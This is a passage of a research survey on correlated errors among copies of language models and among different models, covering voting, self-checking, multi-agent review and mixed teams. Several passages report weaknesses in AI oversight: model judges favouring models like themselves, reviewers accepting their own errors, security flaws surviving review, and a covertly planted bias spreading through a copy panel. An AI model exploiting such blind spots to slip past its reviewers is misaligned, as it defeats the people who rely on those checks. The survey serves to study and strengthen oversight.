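The casino data also show that varied groups can share errors. The geometric mean of all the guesses, which suits numbers that people tend to overestimate wildly, was 19 percent too low in one year, 32 percent too low in another and 86 percent too high in a third. More than 150,000 people took part each year, and adding more would not have removed these errors.

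### Whether instructions can change how copies reason

If a model does hold many human ways of thinking in latent form, different roles, instructions or evidence might bring them out. An experiment with people offers some support for this. The psychologists Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig told participants to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, consider what those reasons implied and then estimate again. Scientific American's *You Know More than You Think* reports that averaging the two estimates achieved about half the gain from averaging with a second person. The second estimates were no more accurate than the first, so the benefit came from combining them. But research by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, described in Chicago Booth's *The Hazards of Second-Guessing*, suggests that making the process of second-guessing more explicit can cancel the gain.

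In the bias-and-noise model, changing the instructions helps if it turns part of the shared bias into errors that differ between copies. Suppose varied instructions do this to half of the squared bias of 4 in the tank example. The group's squared error could then fall to 2 instead of 4, and unlimited copies would be as accurate as 52 varied reasoners rather than 26. If the instructions only make the copies scatter more widely around the same wrong number, the answers will also look diverse, but the floor stays at 4 and it takes more copies to get near it.

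Giving copies different evidence is harder to classify, because it can also change how they reason. A copy that reads only half the reports makes noisier judgments but reasons as before. A copy that has read a manual on military deception may interpret every report differently.

An experiment could separate these possibilities. A researcher would collect several hundred estimation questions whose answers became known only after the model was trained. She would give the same evidence to three teams: a uniform team with identical instructions, a uniform team with varied instructions, and a mixed team whose members are individually about as accurate as the copies. She would write the instructions before seeing the questions, so that her knowledge of the answers could not influence them. Running each instruction many times on each question would average out the noise and show the bias under that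 instruction. Averaging across all the instructions would then show how much bias they share.

If that common bias were as small as the mixed team's, the instructions would be making the copies reason differently, but if it were as large as the bias of the team with identical instructions, they would be adding only noise. To test the effect of dividing the evidence, she could give each member of another uniform team a different part of the file. If that team's remaining bias were smaller than that of copies who read the whole file, dividing the evidence would have changed how the copies reasoned, since it gave them no extra facts.

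When a question has only a few possible answers, one of 50 different instructions will often produce the right answer by luck, which raises coverage without improving selection. The researcher should therefore give every team the same number of attempts and score the answer each team finally chooses. Herzog and Hertwig's result suggests that varied instructions might achieve part of what a different model would, but their participants were estimating facts about the world, and no opponent was choosing questions to exploit their weaknesses.

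## Experiments in which copies answer separately and vote

The simplest way to test a group of copies is to ask each one the same question separately and take the most common answer as the group's. Researchers call this self-consistency and usually describe it as sampling one model many times, but forty samples are equivalent to one answer from each of forty copies that never communicate.

### The early gains

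Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They had models write out their reasoning before answering and drew 40 solutions to each question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Google's model PaLM scored 56.5 percent when it answered once, always choosing the most likely next word, and 74.4 percent when the answer was chosen by a vote over 40 solutions. Larger models gained more from voting, which on arithmetic tests added 3 to 7 points for a model with 20 billion weights and up to 24 points for one with 137 billion.

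Wang and colleagues' explanation was that sound reasoning tends to reach the same answer by whatever route, while mistakes lead to many different answers. The later experiments mostly test whether wrong answers do differ from one another.

### Written reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

Developers now train many models to reason at length before they answer. Comparing such a model with an ordinary one can't isolate the effect of reasoning on errors, because the two also differ in training and often in size. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba that lets users switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Althoubi tested two sizes of Qwen3 in both modes, along with four other models, on 1,171 questions from five tests. Each model answered every question eight times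 in each mode tested, for a total of 74,944 answers.

Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question are identical. If a model gives five wrong answers and four of them are "12", six of the ten pairs match, so the measure is 0.6. Turning on reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, one for each model size on each test. For the larger Qwen3, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on a set of 500 mathematics problems, and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

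Reasoning also made the model more accurate, so the remaining errors came from different and probably harder questions, which might have explained the change. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on only those questions where both settings produced at least two wrong answers. The measure rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions, by a median of 0.12, compared with 0.13 before. The ten original comparisons are not fully independent, since they come from two sets of weights in one model family, but the effect seems solid.

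It is much less clear whether reasoning makes voting less effective. How wrong answers are spread matters on questions that fewer than half the copies get right, and reasoning cut the share of such questions from 37 percent to 14 percent on average. On the 500 mathematics problems, voting removed about a quarter of the errors expected from a single answer, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. When most copies were wrong, voting still produced the right answer 9.8 percent of the time for the reasoning models and 14.4 percent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

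### Repeated mistakes on the law school test

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models the Law School Admission Test, an American multiple-choice exam in logical reasoning and reading comprehension. Each model answered every question five times. Ku concludes that the most capable models' errors are deterministic, because all five copies typically choose the same wrong answer. On the official test released in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 got two of 77 questions wrong on its first attempt, and a vote among its five answers corrected neither.

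Ku's larger set of 1,037 older questions supports a weaker claim. GPT-5's first answer was wrong on 28 of them, and a vote of five copies corrected 18 of those errors without making any right answers wrong. For the five strongest models together, the vote corrected 68 of about 142 first-answer errors and made 11 right answers wrong. So close to half of the errors were slips that most of the other copies avoided. Extra copies would probably not fix the rest, including ten of GPT-5's.

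### Votes that lower accuracy

On harder questions, a vote can do worse than one copy. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers to each GPQA Diamond question from each of two small models not trained for long reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The vote was less likely to be right than a single answer on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 percent for Llama. Voting still raised average accuracy slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama.

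These results fit together because a large vote nearly always returns the model's most common answer. If that answer is wrong, accuracy falls to nearly zero from a single copy's chance of being right, which is always below 50 percent. If it is right, voting can raise accuracy by more than 50 points. Bahuguna found modest losses on many questions and large gains on a few, up to 66 points for one model and 70 for the other.

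Bahuguna formed the hypothesis on 47 of the questions and confirmed it on the other 151. The Llama result is weaker evidence because the model barely beat guessing. GPQA's wrong options are also designed to be plausible, which encourages shared mistakes, so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary questions.

Strong agreement among the copies was a poor sign that their answer was correct. When at least three-quarters of the copies agreed, Qwen copies were right only 52.5 percent of the time and Llama copies 28.6 percent. Confidence did not identify the more reliable copies either. A Qwen copy that disagreed with the most common answer typically still gave its own option odds of hundreds of millions to one over the next best. Althoubi tried giving more weight to confident copies in 280 combinations of method, model and test, and none reliably beat a plain vote.

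### Right answers that lose the vote

Bay and Yearick measured the gap between coverage and voting accuracy in logs of repeated answers. Two of the logs in the table come from Bradley Brown and colleagues, who drew 10,000 answers to each problem.

| Model and test | Answers per problem | One answer right | Vote right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, competition mathematics | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |
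| Llama-3-8B, school mathematics | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B, school mathematics | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% |

For the smallest model, the vote stopped improving at about 64 answers while coverage kept rising. Its 256 answers to a typical problem were only as varied as about 13 equally common answers. Even so, Wang and colleagues' assumption held for many problems. More than half the copies were right on only 20 percent of the problems, but on a further 25 percent the right answer won with a minority of the votes because the wrong answers scattered.

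Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, found a smaller gap with three more capable open models on 150 contest problems. A vote of 16 copies was right 78.4 percent of the time, and at least one of the 16 gave the right answer in 87.7 percent of cases. A perfect judge choosing among the answers would have corrected only 43 percent of the failed votes, because in the rest no copy gave the right answer.

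Ma and Zhang then asked eight more copies and changed the group's answer if enough of them agreed on a different one. When the new copies reasoned about the problem again, they rarely changed the group's answer, and if the first vote was wrong, they usually failed to agree on any answer. Results were better when the copies wrote programs to compute the answer and a computer ran them. When at least six of the eight programs had to agree, this method corrected 2.6 answers per hundred and made no correct answers wrong. Ma and Zhang did not separate the effect of running the programs from the effect of approaching the problem differently.

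### Why the wrong copies agree

The simplest explanation of why copies agree on wrong answers is that the model has a fixed probability of giving each possible answer to a question, and every copy answers independently. Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested this in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026). They estimated the probabilities from some batches of answers, simulated independent votes, and compared the simulated agreement with the agreement in held-out batches. For five open models on two tests, the simulation reproduced essentially all the agreement on wrong answers. This fits Bay and Yearick's finding that copies' errors are almost uncorrelated within a single problem.

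For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, independent draws reproduced 81 to 93 percent of the agreement on GPQA Diamond but only 59 to 78 percent on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. Those answers came from data released with Ding's (2026) *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, for which 53 graduate students each wrote their own instructions and drew 50 answers per question. Zhang and colleagues had used one fixed procedure for the open models. When they let the model's preferences vary from one batch to the next, the simulation more than accounted for the missing agreement. Different wording may have led copies to settle on different wrong answers, which would be mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to vary copies through their instructions. But the data can't distinguish this explanation from a real difference between the model families.

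### Why a more capable model can be a worse crowd of itself

Voting removes scattered errors but leaves repeated ones, so how much it helps depends on how many of each kind a model makes. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted both kinds in nine models with one billion to 72 billion weights. They called an error self-consistent if the model's standard answer and 15 random samples were all the same wrong answer. On science questions, scattered errors became much rarer as models grew, but self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly.

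If a small model makes scattered errors on 25 percent of questions and repeated errors on 5 percent, a vote that removed every scattered error would cut its error rate from 30 percent to 5 percent. For a large model that makes scattered errors on 3 percent and repeated errors on the same 5 percent, such a vote would cut the rate from 8 percent to 5 percent. The large model would gain much less from voting, even though it is far more accurate alone and equally accurate in a group.

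Ding found that copies of GPT-4.1 agreed with one another more than copies of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini did, but were not more accurate. On GPQA Diamond, an average of 89 percent of GPT-4.1's copies backed the most common answer, compared with 82 percent for mini, yet that answer was right 48 percent of the time for GPT-4.1 and 52 percent for mini. When at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's copies agreed, they were wrong 48 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for mini. Ding repeated the test on 48 questions with identical instructions, and GPT-4.1's copies again agreed more without being more accurate. The later stage of training, in which developers adjust a model using human ratings, may teach a model to settle on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but Ding did not test this.

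More capable models don't always gain less from voting. On the larger set of law school questions, voting removed 18 of GPT-5's 28 errors, nearly two-thirds. The less accurate of the two smallest models in Ku's study on those questions was a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion weights. Voting corrected 98 of its answers and spoiled 58, a net gain of 40 on about 430 errors. Althoubi found that, outside the 500 mathematics problems, voting removed 16 percent of the reasoning models' errors and 9 percent of the others'. An operator therefore can't predict from accuracy alone how much a model will gain from voting.

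### What more randomness changes

Operators can make copies vary more by raising the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At temperature T, the model chooses a word with a probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the word's probability at temperature 1. Three words with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent at temperature 1 would have probabilities of about 78, 20 and 2 percent at 0.5, and 47, 33 and 19 percent at 2. The most likely word stays the most likely at every temperature, so if a model chose its answer in a single step, its most common answer would never change.

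A long solution contains thousands of such steps, and the probability of a final answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the routes that lead to it. Changing the temperature can therefore change which answer is most common, for better or worse. Bahuguna's confidence figures suggest that the useful randomness comes early, in the reasoning. When a copy names its option, raising the temperature to 1.2 would still leave odds of tens of millions to one in favor of the option it already prefers.

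Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried several temperatures in a competition with 50 olympiad-level problems, with eight copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b voting on each answer. At temperature 1, the copies solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with scores varying by chance from 34 to 42. Single runs at 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2 solved 38, 40 and 37, all within that range. Giving the copies a mixture of problem-solving strategies produced scores of 38 to 40. These results rule out a large benefit from either change, but they could easily miss a gain of about one point.

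Adding enough randomness also tends to make each copy less accurate. It helps a vote only if it spreads out the wrong answers more than it lowers the share of right ones. Bay and Yearick have proposed a test of whether it does, with at least 200 problems and 256 answers to each at every setting, but have not run it.

### What these tests leave out

All these experiments use questions with short, fixed answers, because a vote needs answers that can be counted. Wang and colleagues pointed out that extending the method to open-ended writing would require a way to tell whether two responses agree. Two copies planning a military campaign or a negotiation would almost never produce the same plan, so someone would have to decide which differences matter. If another copy decided, it might share the planners' blind spots.

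When five copies of GPT-5 voted on 1,037 law school questions, they got ten wrong, which is 99 percent accuracy. No opponent had chosen the questions. Someone who knew which ten the copies missed could set an exam of only those questions, and the same five copies would score zero by voting.

In contests, unlike in these tests, copies also learn how their last move turned out. When a plan is failing, they may notice a mistake that they would miss by rereading the question. The copies in these tests also answer separately, whereas an operator who wanted a good plan would have them read and criticize one another's drafts.

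## Experiments in which copies check and advise one another

Copies that only vote cannot point out one another's mistakes. When copies read one another's work, one may correct another's error, or endorse it if the error comes from a blind spot they share. The results of these experiments depend heavily on whether the models made the errors themselves or the researchers planted them.

### Checking a model's own wrong answers

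*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models catch their own errors. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, and a fresh session of the same model then saw the image, the question and the answer and judged whether the answer was right. These checkers accepted 71 percent of the wrong answers. The rate for models in general is probably lower, because the checkers were much stricter on a sample of ordinary images.

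A lenient checker would accept wrong answers from any model, so Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge the wrong answers of all six, without telling it which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how persuasive each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the checker's own model had written it. At those odds, a model that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers would accept about 70 to 90 percent of its own.

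Hiding the first attempt from a fresh copy helped little. When the copy solved the question again, its answer matched or was compatible with the original error 79 percent of the time. In a smaller sample of 1,503 wrong answers, the fresh copy was right 8 percent of the time.

Advice from such a checker can make answers worse. When Jin and colleagues let the models revise their answers over five rounds using the checker's feedback, average accuracy fell from 41.2 to 38.6 percent. Depending on the set of questions, between 67 and 96 percent of the answers that started wrong were still wrong at the end, and the checker accepted them.

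A narrower task gave better results. One copy proposed a rival answer, and another turned the disagreement into a specific question about the image. A third answered that question without seeing either proposal, and a fourth decided which proposal the observation supported. This procedure accepted 39.5 percent of wrong answers, compared with 58.9 percent for the best alternative method Jin and colleagues tried. Its average success rate across right and wrong answers was 61 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. When the models used it in the five-round test, accuracy stayed at about 41 percent, so the feedback no longer made the answers worse but did not improve them.

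### Blind spots or a taste for one's own style

A model might accept its own errors because it prefers its own writing style, which rewriting the answer could fix, or because it has a blind spot, which rewriting would not fix. To separate the two, Jin and colleagues had models judge equal numbers of right and wrong answers, reasoning that a preference for style should favor both equally. On average, models accepted their own answers more often than other models' answers, by about 10 percentage points when the answers were right and about 18 points when they were wrong.

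The 7-point gap suggests that style is not the whole explanation, but almost all of it came from three of the six models. The 10-point preference for right answers may not be due to style either, since a model that would have given the same answer has a reason to accept it. Copies also repeated the error when they had no text whose style could sway them, which is stronger evidence for blind spots.

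Other research also suggests that only a small part of the problem comes from models favoring answers because they wrote them. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated experiments in which a model chose between its own answer and another model's. They suspected that judges often picked their own wrong answers because the judges could not solve the question and were partly guessing. To test this, they replaced each judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer. One small model had picked its own worse answer 30 percent of the time on a reading test, but it picked other models' worse answers even more often. Only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant after this comparison.

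In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the apparent preference also disappeared under blind judging with suitable controls, but labeling the judge or another model as the author still changed the scores of identical answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), by contrast, models judging medical answers ranked their own higher than outside judges did, even after controls, and favored answers from related models by about the same amount. Hiding the author's identity made little difference.

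Many models share some of this taste. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed 21,828 choices that five models made between descriptions written by people and by models. The five generally preferred model-written text. They had no detectable extra preference for their own, although the data could have missed an effect smaller than about 4 percentage points. Replacing a copy with a different model may therefore leave much of the stylistic bias in place.

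### What a fresh session can catch

Models can sometimes correct an error in a user's message that they would miss in their own reply. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error either into a user's message or into the model's own earlier reply. Fourteen open models that had not been trained for long reasoning reached the right answer 64.5 percent less often, on average, when the error was in their own reply. A model that recovered from 80 percent of a user's errors, for example, would recover from about 28 percent of the same errors in its own reply.

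Tsui calls this gap a blind spot, but it differs from a blind spot that all copies share, because a second copy could correct the error if told that a stranger had written it. Tsui traces the gap to training examples that seldom show writers correcting themselves. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89 percent of the gap. Reasoning models learn from examples full of such corrections, so they probably gain less from having a fresh copy check their work.

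Tsui's result was much weaker for errors the models had made themselves. When Tsui presented those as someone else's, the models caught only 4 to 11 percent, close to the 8 percent that Jin and colleagues' models corrected on a new attempt. A planted error is usually one the model knows how to avoid, so experiments with planted errors are likely to overstate how well copies check one another.

Even so, there are good reasons to expect a fresh session to review work better than the session that produced it. The original session contains the reasoning behind each decision, which may lead the model to defend its choices. It may also be 50,000 tokens long when the finished work is only 5,000, and models tend to overlook material in the middle of long inputs. Finally, a fresh copy has no record of having written the work.

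Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reviews its own work better in a fresh session, using 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts it had written, each with five planted errors. Fresh sessions found 27 percent of the errors, including 40 percent of the most serious ones. They did better than a second review in the original session, but not significantly better than a single review in that session.

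Song initially reported a clear advantage over the single review as well, but later excluded one of its three runs. Most of the findings in that run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song could not confirm that they came from the model. The advantage would still have been significant with that run included.

### A fresh copy or a different model

In a second experiment in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), models from OpenAI and Google reviewed the same 30 pieces of work. The table compares some of the reviewers. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors that a reviewer found with the share of its reports that matched a planted error.

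| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Reports matching a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, original session | 28% | 26% | 27.1 |
| Claude, second review in original session | 23% | 21% | 21.7 |
| Claude, fresh session | 27% | 32% | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 28% | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 34% | 27.0 |

GPT-5.4's lead over a fresh session of Claude was not statistically significant, but with only 30 pieces of work, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Claude scored higher on programs, and GPT-5.4 scored much higher on tutorials.

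Song found the clearest difference when combining reviews. One fresh session of Claude found 56 of the 150 errors, and adding a second raised the total to 64. Adding a GPT-5.4 review instead raised it to 85, significantly more than with two Claude sessions. But pairing Claude with GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than using GPT-5.4 twice, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing models. Individual Claude runs found between 29 and 56 errors, and the main comparison used the best run.

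The records have other weaknesses. Song excluded the same doubtful run and 14 failed calls to the other models, and has no raw output for any of the Claude reviews. The automatic scoring could credit a reviewer for reporting any problem on the right line. It may also have undercounted the problems found by the Claude reviews in English, because it compared their words with descriptions in Korean.

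### When copies discuss a decision

Larger groups can influence one another over several rounds. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave copies of a model different roles and had them score the same item five times, seeing the group's latest work after each round. They used three measures of how the scores changed:

- Conformity means that the variance of the members' scores falls from one round to the next.
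- Polarization means that the average score moves closer to the nearer end of the scale.
- Inertia means that the average score changes less in each round than it did in the one before.

Suppose four reviewers, scoring on a scale from 1 to 5, show all three tendencies. Their scores are 2, 3, 4 and 5 in the first round, 3, 4, 4 and 5 in the second, and 4, 4, 4 and 5 in the third. The variance falls from 1.25 to 0.5 to 0.19, while the average rises from 3.5 to 4 to 4.25.

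In groups of every model that Ganesh and colleagues tested, scores rose, converged and then levelled off, whether the task was coding, hiring or reviewing scientific papers. In most settings the variance of the scores fell to half its starting level or less, and the last change in the average score was typically less than about a fifth of the first. This doesn't prove that a group is wrong, because good reviewers of steadily improving code would show the same pattern, so evidence of harm has to come from what the groups produced.

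In the coding test, one copy filled in 280 unfinished programs in which security flaws were easy to introduce, and four others reviewed its work for security, correctness, efficiency and readability. The first copy then revised the code using their reviews. A program that scans code for known kinds of flaws checked the results. The reviews reduced the overall rate of flaws by up to half, which is good evidence that copies can correct one another.

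However, some flaws became more common over the rounds in the programs that the reviewers rated ready to use. These included open redirects, which let an attacker make a trusted site forward visitors to a harmful address, and log injection, which lets an attacker insert false entries into a program's records. Ganesh and colleagues found that the copy writing the code kept reintroducing such flaws and that the reviewers became too confident. More programs also passed review as the reviewers' scores rose, which may account for part of the increase.

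Several models amplified the same flaws. An attacker could learn which flaws survive review and look for them in every program the copies wrote.

In the hiring test, four copies scored 8,000 versions of résumés, in which details such as hobbies and languages hinted at the applicant's ethnicity and gender. Ganesh and colleagues secretly told one copy to favor certain groups for two rounds and then withdrew the instruction. The bias spread to the other copies and remained afterward. In one model they studied further, early interference had a larger effect than the same interference later. An opponent who could influence one copy at the start of a discussion might therefore sway the whole group.

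In the third test, three copies reviewed 1,950 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, a fourth summarized the discussion, and a fifth answered as the author. Over the rounds, the gap between research fields' average scores widened, and every model favored the same fields. This is weaker evidence of error because the experiment had no independent measure of which papers deserved higher scores.

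Ganesh and colleagues tried two remedies, changing the random seed and mixing models within a team. Changing the seed, which determines a model's chance choices, produced different scores and code but the same overall tendencies. Teams that mixed models also amplified particular flaws, spread the planted bias and widened the gap between fields. But each evaluator used a different model only on the hiring panels. In the coding and paper-review tests, all the reviewers on a panel used the same model.

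### Roles that add little variety

Operators often assign copies different roles in the hope that they will reason differently. Patel (2026), in *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees*, asked three copies of a small model to answer 100 school mathematics questions as a methodical solver, a skeptical verifier and a concise expert. Patel converted each copy's written reasoning into a list of numbers and compared the lists. The average similarity between lists was 0.89, where 1 means they point in the same direction. By a related measure, the three copies produced about 2.2 distinct lines of reasoning.

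These figures measure how similar the texts were, not how often the copies made the same mistake. Solutions to the same problem should resemble each other, especially if they are correct, and a different method of converting the text gave a higher similarity. The result shows that the roles changed the reasoning less than one would expect from their names, but it does not show that three copies provide only as much information as two independent judgments.

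Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied copies that discussed ideas before writing research proposals. They estimated how many distinct ideas each set of proposals contained, using a measure that matched expert judgments of variety in 87 percent of comparisons. Copies playing early-career researchers who worked as equals scored 8.08. Copies playing experts from different fields scored lowest, at 4.65, although that team seemed designed for variety. The expert team's proposals received slightly higher quality ratings, but the model that wrote the proposals also rated them.

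Making the group larger also helped little. As it grew from three copies to seven, the score per member fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

Proposals were more varied when the discussion format kept the copies apart for a time. They varied most at the start when each copy wrote its ideas before reading the others', and splitting the group into smaller teams made disagreement last longer. But Chen and colleagues measured how much the proposals varied, and copies that propose different plans can still share a mistaken assumption. Copies of GPT-5.1 also tended to stay within the same narrow range of ideas whatever their roles or discussion format.

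## Copies compared with mixtures of different models

If roles and instructions add little variety to a team of copies, an operator could replace some copies with different models. How much this helps depends on why copies err together. Errors that come from sharing weights should become less common when the weights differ. But developers train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods, so models from different companies may make many of the same mistakes.

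### Identical or only trained alike

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured both kinds of sharing. They gave 15 open models, with 3 to 72 billion weights each, 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, and collected 2.5 million answers. They measured errors in powers of ten, so a guess of 1,000 for a true value of 100 is off by one.

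Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for two answers from different models. By the formula for the effective number of judgments, thirty answers from one model are equivalent to 1.10 independent judgments, and thirty from different models are equivalent to 1.65. At a correlation of 0.591, even an unlimited number of different models would be equivalent to only 1.7.

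If the models' errors vary by similar amounts, the two correlations imply that roughly 59 percent of the variance in a typical error is common to different models, another 32 percent is common only to copies of the same model, and the remaining 9 percent is chance. Nearly two-thirds of the error variance that copies share would therefore remain if every copy were replaced with a different model.

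Similar training may not explain all of the error the models share. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but the models' errors were still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69 after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this tendency. Confusing questions or mistakes in the answer key could also make models appear to err together, though removing the suspect entries, 5.5 percent of the key, changed the result little. The models were small and answered without long reasoning, so the division between shared and unshared error could be different for the best current models.

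### How often different models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied many more models, using records from two public leaderboards that rank models by test scores. The leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face had answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford University's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair had missed and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong option.

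When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42 percent of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60 percent of the time on HELM. Random choice among the wrong options would have produced 13 percent and 33 percent. Some agreement above chance is expected, because test writers try to make wrong options tempting, and people who miss a question may well choose the same one. But tempting options can't explain why some pairs agreed much more than others.

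On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average chose the same wrong option nearly 14 points more often than two average models. Pairs from the same company agreed about 7 points more often on Hugging Face and 2 points more often on HELM. Sharing a basic network design added about 8 points on Hugging Face. The effect of accuracy remained after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design, so it isn't only due to successful companies releasing several related models.

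An operator who mixes models may also choose near-copies without knowing it. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared judgment affects job applicants. Twenty models rated 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so error doesn't account for the whole gap, but an applicant whom the models undervalued would gain little by applying to more firms.

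Shared errors can also make a vote among different models worse than the best of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

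### Measuring similarity

Counting only shared mistakes ignores how confident the models were. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that uses the probability each model gives to every option and adjusts for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

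Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would give the same answer to a question if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, and each question has n options, it is

p₁p₂ + (1−p₁)(1−p₂)/(n−1)

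The two terms cover agreement on right answers and chance agreement on the same wrong answer. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and a κ of 1 means they always agree.

Suppose two models answer four-option questions with complete confidence and are each right 80 percent of the time. Their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65 percent. If they actually agree on 86 percent of the questions, κ is (0.86 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.6.

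Goel and colleagues first used the measure to study models as judges. Nine models marked answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers, and every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. Similar models are often also more accurate, but the relationship remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67 percent of the answers from a Llama model made by Meta. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51 percent and the small Qwen model scored 41 percent.

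The judge models probably accepted mistakes they would have made themselves, as copies do when they check their own work, so a reviewer model from another company offers less protection than people might expect.

They then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and a different network design, Mamba, did not seem enough to reverse it. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

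Newer results also show that the best models share errors across companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Six leading judges were equivalent to 1.9 independent ones. The correlation between a leading model and an open one was only 0.07, but the models that differed most from the leaders were generally less accurate.

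Company names are a poor guide to which models will err differently, so an operator who wants variety has to measure the errors directly. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), pairs from different model families had more strongly correlated errors than pairs from the same family, 0.60 against 0.48, though the difference disappeared after adjustment for ability. In the study of 67 models, Chen found slightly higher correlations within families than across them, 0.53 against 0.46 on one set of questions and 0.40 against 0.38 on a harder set. In the fact-checking experiment in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), using a judge from another family brought no benefit. Across the experiment's six arrangements, replacing the judge helped most, by 10 points, where the replacement's errors differed most from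 the original's.

### Questions that defeat every model

Chen found that all 67 models tested failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the leading models of June 2026. A simulation that used the correlation between every pair of models predicted that all of them would fail on 2.3 percent of the problems.

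With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. The key may also have wrong answers for some of the 17, which would make models that solved them look mistaken. But shared failures also appeared on another kind of test. Chen tried 18 models on 63 hard programming problems, using other programs to check whether their code worked, and all 18 failed on the same five.

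Question format affected how often all the models failed on the same question. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, and for each question, at least one model answered correctly. When Chen removed the options and had the models write their own answers, all of them failed on the same ten questions, or 12.7 percent. Average accuracy fell from 66 to 51 percent.

Multiple-choice tests hide blind spots that models share, because a model guessing at random among four options will still be right a quarter of the time. If fifty models guessed independently, the chance that all of them would be wrong is less than one in a million. Most of the tests in this section are multiple choice, so they probably underestimate how often all the models in a mixed team would fail on problems without listed answers, such as planning against an opponent.

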